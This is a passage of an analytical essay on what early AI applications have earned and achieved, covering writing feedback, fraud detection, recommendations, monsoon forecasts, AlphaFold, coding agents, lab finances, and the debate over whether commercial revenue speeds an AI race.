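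Much of the favourable evidence concerns revision. Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, found that secondary pupils who received AI feedback revised their texts more successfully and felt more motivated than pupils who received none. A 2023 review of 20 studies with 2,800 students, described in ASCD's *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback*, found a medium average benefit from automated feedback. That average covers both revised drafts and new writing tasks, and results varied so widely that the reviewers recommended combining automated feedback with help from teachers.

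Most studies comparing AI with teachers have been small. *AI-Assisted Writing Feedback for Enhancing Secondary Students’ Writing Skills* divided 60 Turkish high-school students who were learning English into two groups, which received feedback from either an AI assistant or a teacher for eight weeks. The AI group improved more from a writing test at the start to another at the end. A separate test is better evidence of learning than a revised draft, but with about 30 students in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly ±0.5 standard deviations.

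In a doctoral thesis, Junaid compared teacher feedback, automated feedback and a combination of the two among 74 students at a Saudi university. Writing improved in the short term with all three. Since every group got feedback, part of the improvement may have come from writing more essays.

Students' opinions are easier to collect but are weaker evidence of learning. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) analysed nearly 3,000 judgements of AI feedback from 283 Estonian university students. The students usually found the feedback helpful. About a tenth of the judgements were negative, and these became more common towards the end of the semester, perhaps because the novelty had worn off or the advice had become repetitive.

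AI feedback can be useful even if it is no better than a teacher's. A teacher who spends ten minutes on each of thirty essays needs five hours to mark one assignment, which limits how often the class can write. If AI commented on the first drafts, the same teacher could set two essays instead of one and keep those five hours for the final versions. Whether pupils would write better by the end of the year depends on how many act on the comments and how many let the model rewrite their essays.

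## What does data mining yield?

Data mining made money decades before language models did, partly because a data-mining program often only has to produce a number, such as the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, while an AI tutor has to hold a child's attention. Companies use data mining to stop fraud, recommend films and target advertisements. Its public benefits are harder to measure, because a correct prediction helps only if someone receives it in time and can act on it.

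### Four ways to search records

Classification sorts records into categories that someone has already defined. Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 old loans, each marked as repaid or not. A program finds that 30% of borrowers with large debts and a recent missed payment failed to repay, compared with 3% of the rest. If the pattern also holds for loans outside those records, the bank can use it to sort new applicants.

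Clustering sorts similar records into groups that nobody has defined in advance. Suppose a supermarket knows how often its customers visit and how much they spend. A program picks two customers at random, puts everyone else with the more similar of the two, and calculates the average of each group. It then moves each customer to the group with the closer average, recalculates the averages, and repeats these steps until nobody changes groups. It might end with one group that spends about £90 once a week and another that spends about £10 most days. A person still has to decide what the groups mean and whether two was the right number.

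Association analysis finds items that occur together more often than they would by chance. If 100 of 1,000 shopping baskets contain pasta and 200 contain tomato sauce, about 20 should contain both if the purchases are unrelated. If 60 do, people who buy one are unusually likely to buy the other, and the shop may gain little by discounting both at once.

Outlier detection is the search for records that differ sharply from the rest. Suppose a household's daily water use averages 350 litres, with a standard deviation of 30 litres, and one day it uses 2,000. That is 55 standard deviations above the average, so the water company should ask about a leak. The company can't tell from the meter readings alone whether the water leaked or filled a large paddling pool.

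### Why most fraud alarms are false

Banks use classification and outlier detection to find fraud. If 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the frauds but also flags 1% of the genuine payments, it will flag 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

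Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, about 8%, are for actual fraud. The detector rarely flags a genuine payment, but there are 999 genuine payments for every fraud.

It can still save money. The average card fraud in Britain cost £158 in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which covers the country's banks and card companies. If each of the 900 true alarms prevents a loss of that size, the bank saves £142,200. It comes out ahead if each check costs less than about £13. At £2 a check, it spends £21,780 and keeps about £120,000.

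False alarms also annoy customers. If a tenth of the people wrongly flagged abandon their purchase, and each lost sale costs £20 in profit, the false alarms cost another £20,000. The bank could avoid some false alarms by ignoring small payments. With an 8% chance of fraud, a £2 check is worth making only if more than about £24 is at risk. But thieves sometimes test a stolen card with a cheap purchase, so the sum at risk can be much larger than the payment.

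Checking each alarm is worth less if fraud is rarer. The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* puts fraud at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area in 2024. If 20 payments in a million were fraudulent, the same detector would raise 18 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At £158 a fraud, a check would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 28p, which might cover an automatic text message but not a phone call.

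Fewer false alarms therefore save money even if the detector catches no more fraud. Visa (2026) advertises a system for transfers between bank accounts that it says cuts unnecessary alerts by more than 40%. In the example, a 40% cut would remove about 4,000 false alarms, save £8,000 in checks and raise the share of alarms that are real to 13%.

### Fraud, films and advertising

According to UK Finance, British card companies prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025 and lost £595 million. They stopped 69p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal, up from 61p in 2016. Over the same period, losses fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. Data mining accounts for only part of this, because chips, passcodes and alert staff also stop fraud.

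Criminals have adapted by tricking people into sending the money themselves. Losses from this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025 to £576 million. There are far fewer signs of fraud for a detector to pick up when the real customer makes the payment on their usual phone. UK Finance adds that investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual.

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). That was 6.43 cents per $100 spent, down from 6.58 cents a year earlier. On total spending of almost $52 trillion, the drop is worth about $780 million a year. Visa (2025) reported that it blocked $40 billion of attempted fraud in 2024, more than worldwide card fraud losses that year. This figure probably overstates the money saved, since a thief who tries the same card five times may add to the total five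 times.

Netflix offers some of the best evidence on recommendations. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewers' choices to the records of two million users and about 7,000 titles. They then estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix used a simpler method:

| Method | Change in viewing |
|---|---|
| The method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
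| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Titles picked at random | −16% |

The ten-year-old method, matrix factorization, describes each viewer and film with a short list of numbers that fit past viewing. Suppose a viewer's numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, and a film's are 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying the paired numbers and adding the results gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, a strong match. A film with 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.18. The two numbers might roughly correspond to comedy and horror, but the method works without any concept of either.

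To put the 4% loss in money terms, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) compares it to the effect of going back from matrix factorization to popularity lists, which Netflix staff valued in 2015 at more than $1 billion a year. These are estimates from a model, mostly by people with a financial stake in Netflix, and the company did not switch methods. But Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a randomized experiment that changed how prominently Netflix displayed different kinds of titles, and the model's predictions of what people would watch instead were fairly accurate. People who watch more may be enjoying better films or only staying up later, and the researchers made no precise claim about how much viewers benefit.

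Targeted advertising brings in far more money. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, but it would have earned much of that without any targeting. Wernerfelt and colleagues measured one part of targeting's value in a randomized experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Meta's sites. Without data on what people did on other websites and apps, the typical cost of winning an extra customer would have risen 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19. The public gains less than advertisers do, because some of those customers would otherwise have bought from a rival.

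Data mining became useful without anything near human intelligence. HNC Software was selling a fraud detector based on a neural network in 1992, and Amazon was recommending products by 1998. Each program did one narrow task in a field that suited early AI because records were plentiful and mistakes did little harm. "Knowledge mining" thus became useful one field at a time, without the common core that Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000 would provide it.

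### From a forecast to a harvest

A farmer who mistakes an early shower for the monsoon can lose the whole crop to the dry spell that follows. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers weekly forecasts of when the lasting rains would begin.

In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they made these forecasts, starting from what a farmer already knows. In one part of India, the rains have started in the week after 26 June in about 9% of years. If they haven't started by 26 June, a farmer can rule out every year with an earlier start, which leaves about 21% of years. The chance that they start in the coming week is therefore 9 ÷ 21, or about 42%. A forecast has to improve on this figure, rather than on the 9%, to be useful.

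The team then added rainfall forecasts from two AI models, one from Google and one from Europe's weather centre. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes the test of six models that helped them choose the pair. They measured error as the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for none. One week ahead, the combined forecast had about 15% less error than the farmer's own reasoning would give. The advantage shrank at longer range but lasted for four weeks. The AI models alone weren't good enough to send out forecasts more than a week ahead.

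The 2025 season was a hard test for the forecasts because the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. According to *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, the forecasts predicted the pause. But in seven of the areas covered, the rains had begun before the first message went out.

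These results show that the predictions were good, but not that farmers gained from them. The institute quotes the economist Michael Kremer, one of the project's leaders, as saying that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. At the time, the researchers had not yet surveyed farmers to find out how many had read the messages or acted on them.

Better evidence of a benefit comes from an earlier randomized trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. Its forecast came from a statistical method developed at Germany's Potsdam Institute, not from the later AI models. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that farmers planted 22% less land when they learned that the rains would come later than they had expected, and 21% more when they learned that the rains would come earlier. Among all farmers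 offered the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%, or about 93 cents a month, and a broad measure of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations.

The gain in consumption is uncertain. *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found only small changes among farmers who got good or bad news from the forecast, and these could have been due to chance. Floods also disrupted the harvest, so the effects on profit are hard to interpret.

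Profit may be the wrong measure. A cautious farmer might accept a lower average profit to reduce the risk of losing everything, and would be better off for it. Aitken and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether farmers change their decisions. This is easier to measure than profit, but people also change their plans in response to bad advice, so a change is evidence of a benefit only if the forecast is sound and farmers understand it.

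OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to expand the programme by helping governments bring weather and crop disease forecasts to 100 million farmers within three years. That is 60 cents a farmer, less than the estimated gain in one person's monthly food consumption in Telangana. The forecasts could be worth their cost even if the true benefit were a small fraction of that estimate.

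### Old drugs and protein shapes

Finding new uses for existing drugs can save years, because doctors already know a good deal about the drugs' safety. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI searched a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases for a possible COVID-19 treatment. The search pointed to baricitinib, an arthritis drug that might calm inflammation and make it harder for the virus to enter cells.

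This prediction became a treatment only after randomized trials. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, which included about 8,000 hospital patients, 12.4% of those assigned baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13.6% of the others. Doctors were already testing other drugs that calm inflammation, so someone might have tried baricitinib without the search, though perhaps later. The same trial found that hydroxychloroquine, which had also looked promising in laboratory dishes, did not reduce deaths.

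Predicting protein shapes is further removed from patient care. A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the order of the units. It learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out. It also uses a form of association, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together from one species to another probably touch when the protein folds.

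In a 2020 blind test of predicting protein shapes, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted shapes. A chemist can use one to design a molecule that fits a protein, but the molecule may still be poisonous or useless. The clearest benefit so far is to researchers. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new laboratory-tested structures. Some of that difference may be because more productive laboratories adopted it sooner.

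### When language models do the searching

Older data-mining programs usually needed someone to put the facts into a table first, but a language model can make the table from letters, reports or transcripts. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that its team used several language models to code and label unstructured data, under close human supervision.

Rare events cause the same trouble here as in fraud detection. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 discharge letters, and 500 of them mention a fall at home. If a model flags all 500 but also wrongly flags 3% of the rest, the hospital will count 1,985 falls, almost four times the true number. Staff could discover the error by reading a hundred of the flagged letters.

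Agents can also run the analysis. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024), a list that Thompson still updates, describes an October 2026 project by OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research. Thousands of agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells, each studying one gene and checking the published research on it. They finished in 32 minutes, while people would have needed an estimated several months to a year. The agents reproduced earlier findings and suggested new leads on brain disease, which laboratories still have to test.

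Amateurs can now attempt such work too. That same month, Rishit Vora, a software engineer with no training in astronomy, used Anthropic's Claude to search more than 10 million brightness records from a NASA telescope. It took eight days to find a star that dims slightly every 36 days, probably because a planet passes in front of it.

### Finding patterns that aren't there

The more patterns a program tests, the more false ones it finds. Researchers often accept a pattern if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If they test 1,000 patterns and none is real, about 50 will pass anyway. Reporting only those 50 can make noise look like a series of discoveries.

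Searches usually test a mix of real and false patterns. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate patterns are real, and the test passes 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. It passes 80 real patterns and 45 false ones, so more than a third of the apparent discoveries are wrong.

One remedy is to make the standard stricter by dividing 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.005%. False patterns would then rarely pass, but many weak real ones would fail too. Another remedy is to repeat the test on fresh data. Of the 125 patterns that passed, about 64 real ones and two false ones would pass again.

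Choosing the best of several forecasting models creates a similar problem, because the chosen model may have done best in the test years only by chance. Aitken and colleagues therefore also tested their monsoon forecast on the years 1965 to 1978, which they had excluded from the main comparison. It still beat the farmer's own reasoning, but by less and only up to three weeks ahead. They also archived each 2025 forecast publicly as they made it, so nobody could adjust it after the rains came.

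Vora took a similar precaution by publishing the exact times when the star should dim again. According to Thompson, a standard tool estimated the chance of a false alarm at about 0.3%, but observations due in February and May 2027 will be a better test, because no search could have picked the star for dips that hadn't happened yet.

Searching fresh data can't establish whether a discovery is new. In November 2026 a team of 48 AI agents searched laser scans of about 1,200 square kilometres of Mexican jungle and found what looked like an unrecorded Maya site, with a plaza and a pyramid. Mexico's archaeology institute had no record of it, but Thompson's list marked the find as withdrawn on 11 November because archaeologists had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper that the agents had missed.

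## Which early abilities have earned money?

Programming has probably earned more than any other use of language models. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and is best known for its coding agent, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The known earnings from customer service and education are far smaller. The gains to buyers are less clear, because programmers with AI write much more code but release only somewhat more software.

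### The forecast about source code

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called source code the natural domain of AI. He reasoned that people have a part of the brain for seeing but none for programs, so a human programmer is like a blind painter, and AI could supply the missing sense. He advised against trying to replace human experts. Earlier promises to do so had attracted investors but failed. He preferred "mundane AI" that would quietly help programmers, first by finding bugs and later as part of the programming language.

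He also thought the market was big enough. By his account, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest cut in the cost of software would save companies a lot of money. He expected an industry to grow around the AI behind those savings, bringing in more programmers, more computing power and private companies with their own reasons to improve the AI.

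Much of this came true, but about twenty years later and in a different way. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant based on a language model, went on general sale in 2022. Yudkowsky had planned an open-source core with a module for each field, but the companies that succeeded trained closed models on vast amounts of text and code. Those models are good at programming largely because there is so much code to learn from and a computer can test the results, and neither reason depends on a special sense for programs.

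Programming is also easy to sell. Suppose a programmer costs an employer $150,000 a year and a coding agent costs $200 a month, the highest price that InterCapital lists for an individual subscription to Anthropic's Claude. The agent pays for itself if it saves 1.6% of the programmer's time, or about 40 minutes a week.

Banks were buying AI fraud detectors in 1992, before AI programming made money. But those detectors did little to fund research on general AI, and Yudkowsky's forecast was about an ability that would fund that research.

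### What the laboratories earn

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion by that November and was above $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital. Annualized revenue is sales from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the whole company's annualized revenue at $14 billion that same month, so Claude Code brought in about 18%. Coding's total share was larger, because other companies buy access to Anthropic's models to run their own coding tools.

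Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's total revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It had rented extra computing power at short notice, which costs much more than power under its long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

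OpenAI earned less and lost far more. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, excluding $2.6 billion in share-based pay. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) gives the full loss of $13.5 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
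| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Operating loss per $1 of revenue | 3 cents | $1.35 |

Anthropic's figures come from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI is still a private company, and its figures come from press reports of what it told investors.

OpenAI's revenue figures can also be confusing. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, although quarterly revenue of $10 billion amounts to only $40 billion a year. Part of the gap arises because sales grew during the quarter and the annualized figure is based on the latest sales. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that companies calculate annualized revenue in different ways and that OpenAI declined to explain its method. The $50 billion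 figure was about 20% below the company's internal target and had barely changed in two months.

Published figures divide revenue by type of customer more often than by use. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* attributes more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue to businesses and other institutions. At OpenAI, businesses account for more than half. Advertising in ChatGPT brings in about 6%, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), and the chatbot has more than 100 million paying users. If all the remaining revenue came from those users, they would pay an average of at most about $18 a month.

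Anthropic earns more than that from office workers who don't write code, but still not much. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that businesses pay an average of less than $75 a month for each such user. But 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. Citing the company's prospectus, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of them could therefore undo months of growth.

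Yudkowsky predicted that programming would fund an AI industry, and Anthropic's sales now come close to covering its costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. OpenAI depends much more on its investors, since it expects to spend $45 billion more this year than it takes in. Anthropic's position could change, because it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and Anthropic can pay it only if sales keep growing or investors provide the rest.

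### What did buyers of coding tools get?

High revenue shows that buyers expect a benefit, but a company may buy a tool because its rivals have, or because nobody has yet checked whether it helps.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that was later reversed did not rise.

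That is somewhat reassuring about quality, but if the company still reverses 2% of changes after doubling output, someone has to find twice as many faulty ones. A change can also work without being worth making, and the order to double output gave developers a reason to submit one large change as two small ones.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

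A bottleneck could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a release takes 100 days, of which programmers spend 36 writing code and 64 deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting for approval. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, the 36 days shrink to about 13, the whole release takes about 77, and the team can put out 30% more releases a year. Even if writing code took no time, a release would still take 64 days. Further gains have to come from the other tasks, which is one reason companies now sell agents that test and review code as well as write it.

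Downloads may have grown weakly because people have only so much use for new software, and the extra releases may be minor updates or programs that nobody had thought worth writing before. Public download counts could also understate the benefit because they leave out companies' internal tools.

Even so, the tools can be worth much more than their price. If 30% more output from a $150,000 programmer were worth 30% of the programmer's cost, the employer would get $45,000 of extra work a year for a $2,400 subscription. If that work were worth only a tenth as much, its value would be $4,500, still more than the price. The net gain is smaller for teams that run many agents all day and pay by the amount of text processed, since their bills can be many times higher.

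Competition has passed some of the benefit on to buyers. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, equal to 3.5% of its third-quarter sales. Rijo quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 does a task for about 40% less than the previous model. Buyers whose needs stay the same will pay less each year, so the seller has to find new work for its models to keep its revenue level.

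### Answering customers

Customer service has many of the features that suited programming to early AI. Companies keep records of millions of conversations, most questions are routine, and a person can take over when the software fails. Sierra, a start-up that sells AI customer-service agents, announced annualized revenue of $100 million in November 2025, a tenth of Claude Code's that month.

Tools that assist human agents provide good evidence of what buyers get. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff whose employer gave them, at different times, an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced staff became faster and better. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps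 because the suggestions distracted them or tempted them to stop thinking.

Replacing staff altogether has worked less well. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 people. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. A company saves money as soon as a chatbot closes a conversation, but if the customer gave up in frustration, the lost business may not show up in the accounts until much later.

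Revelio Labs, a company that analyses data on workers, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

Comparing employment with its peak may understate the change. If employment had kept growing by 3% a year for almost three years, it would now be about 15% higher than it is. But the timing alone can't establish that AI caused the shortfall. Companies also moved enquiries to websites and apps, and some had hired heavily during the pandemic.

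The fall has not reached everyone. The Philippine industry association says that its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who move on find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay, so the employer's saving is partly a loss to its former staff.

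### Why does education earn so little?

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, is one of the most successful educational software companies. The app counts as an AI tutor because it chooses exercises based on each learner's earlier answers. Duolingo's revenue in 2024 was $748 million. Anthropic took in that much every four days in the third quarter of 2026. Fewer than one in ten of Duolingo's monthly users paid for the app.

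Schools have little to spend on software for each pupil. Licensing an AI tutor for all of the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools at $30 a year each would cost $1.5 billion a year, or about eight days of Anthropic's revenue. One programmer's $200-a-month subscription costs as much as 80 of those licences. The programmer's employer can recover that cost within weeks, but a child who learns fractions may not earn more because of it for fifteen years, and the school will receive none of that money.

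Language models have taken revenue from some education companies. Revenue at Chegg, which sold students worked solutions to homework problems, fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024, and the company blamed much of the decline on students turning to AI for answers. This switch may not have hurt learning, since copying a solution teaches students equally little whether it comes from Chegg or a chatbot.

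Low revenue is weak evidence that tutors do little good. The pupils in Sierra Leone gained from a model they didn't pay for, and users keep much of the value of a free or cheap tutor as consumer surplus. But revenue affects which products companies improve. A laboratory that earns billions from programmers will probably fix a fault in its coding agent before a fault in how its model explains long division.

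### Did the product become the company?

In a 2002 exchange with Reason, Yudkowsky argued that a good commercial product could be worse for an AI project than a bad one. The team goes back to its research after a bad product fails, but a good one brings customers, managers and investors who want the next version, until the "interim product" becomes the company's main business.

Most start-ups failed, and he also put his own chance of success at no better than 50%, however good the idea. He might have been more willing to try if he had still expected the singularity in 2030.

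To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose a team needs ten years to build a general AI. It could first spend three years on a company which, if it succeeded, would pay for enough people to finish the research in five years. The total would then be eight years if the company succeeded and thirteen if it failed. Starting the company would save time on average only if its chance of success was above 60%, and Yudkowsky gave himself a lower chance than that.

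Yudkowsky objected to substitutes. He wrote the next day that his institute could use the revenue from true by-products, and that US tax rules allowed a nonprofit to earn it.

Earlier in the exchange, Reason argued that a sideline "wasn't all that destructive" if it brought in the revenue a project needed to stay afloat. The calculation above assumes that the team can pay its staff for ten years. If its money will run out in two, it can't finish the direct route, so even a detour with poor odds is better than none.

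OpenAI's early history supports Reason. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion but received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Without that step, it could hardly have paid for the computing power behind its later models.

Later events look more like Yudkowsky's warning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a last resort. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in February 2026. Advertising is a sideline with its own staff and customers, and a company can improve it for years without getting closer to general AI.

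Yet OpenAI kept to its original path. In September 2026, while serving tens of millions of subscribers, it published the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. It could do both because the subscribers and the mathematicians used the same line of models.

Anthropic is a clearer case of a lab becoming a business. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, concludes from the company's prospectus that it "is no longer a lab" but a business with satisfied customers. Its product also builds the next model. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code, through coding agents, to agents that hand hours of work to other agents. The last step Anthropic foresees is "closing the loop", a form of recursive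 self-improvement in which AI builds and trains its own successor. The coding agent that customers pay for is a step towards that.

Google DeepMind followed a third course, relying on its owner's profits. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, search advertising paid for years of research that had no customers, including the program that mastered the board game Go and the first version of AlphaFold. DeepMind did not report a profit until 2020, and its revenue came from other companies in the same group. The arrangement resembled Reason's sideline on a much larger scale, except that the business funding the research came first and other people ran it. But in April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined laboratory has since put much of its effort into Gemini, a commercial model.

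These three are among the survivors, so they make products look safer than they are. A sideline can't sustain a project if too few people pay for it. Inflection AI raised about $1.3 billion in 2023 and built a friendly chatbot called Pi. Within a year Microsoft had hired its leaders and most of its staff, and the remaining company switched to selling AI to businesses.

On balance, Reason was right that projects of this size need a product to sell, or a parent company with one, and Yudkowsky was right that a successful product changes what a company focuses on. His larger fear, that the product would lead the company away from general AI, has so far proved mistaken for laboratories that sell their main model. It may still apply to advertising or to a chatbot designed mainly to keep people talking.

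### Does revenue speed up a race?

If products help to build general AI, they may also bring it before anyone can make it safe. Revenue attracts investment, which pays for the chips needed to make better models, and those models bring in more revenue. Rivals then have to spend more to keep up. On this view, Yudkowsky was wrong to worry that profitable by-products would distract from work on general AI, because the danger is that they speed it up.

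The accounts give this objection some support. Azhar reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing when GPT-6.2 disappointed early testers. A laboratory that delayed its next model by six months for extra safety tests could therefore lose much of its business if its rivals did not also wait. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

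Large spending commitments make waiting even harder, because a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing has to keep selling to pay its debts, even if its researchers advise waiting.

Commercial pressure can also change priorities inside a laboratory. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Selling widely also brings in some dangerous customers. Anthropic estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. That share of third-quarter sales alone would be roughly $1 billion.

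The laboratories reply that if one of them stopped alone, it would achieve little, since less careful companies would carry on and take its customers. Anthropic has also long argued that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, which only a company with a large income can afford to build. According to Mowshowitz, it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide agreement. In June 2026 it called for a wider debate about recursive self-improvement, and Nolan (2026) quotes it as saying that "people outside AI companies should be involved".

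Some researchers distrust the call. Scientific American reports that it came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics see such warnings as a business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

Anthropic's legal structure offers a partial safeguard. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' profit against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can generally elect a majority of the board and whose members have no financial stake. But the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The safeguard therefore depends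 largely on a few people who would have to give up a great deal of revenue to use it.

One company can't stop a race by itself, but it may still affect the race by joining. Anthropic's success with business customers gave OpenAI a reason to push harder into the same market, and both have since cut prices. It is hard to say how much slower progress would have been otherwise, because OpenAI and Google were competing before Anthropic had any revenue, and investors might have given the same money to someone else.

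The objection is much weaker against a tutor or a fraud detector. A fraud detector trained only on bank records does nothing to advance general AI. A tutor that runs on a laboratory's language model sends the laboratory some money, but very little. If $5 of each $30 licence went to the model's supplier, and every pupil in American public schools had one, the supplier would receive $250 million a year, which is as much as Anthropic earned in about a day and a half.

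## What can donors achieve that markets do not?

Donors can pay for services that would do a lot of good but could never earn back their cost. AI tutors for poor children are a clear case, because the children's families can pay little. Donors can also fund trials large enough to show whether a service works. Companies have less reason to do this, since their rivals would learn the answer for free.

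### How much benefit does revenue miss?

Suppose five families would pay at most $40, $25, $20, $10 and $5 a month for an AI tutor, and one more pupil costs the company almost nothing. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it earns most by charging $20. Three families then buy, and the company takes in $60 of the $100 that the tutor would be worth to all five. The first two families get $25 of consumer surplus between them. The last two go without and lose $15 of benefit that would have cost almost nothing to provide.

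The gap is much larger for AI chatbots, which most people use free. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum of money, picked at random for each person from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each sum, the researchers calculated an average value of $124.50 a month per user in March 2026, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users.

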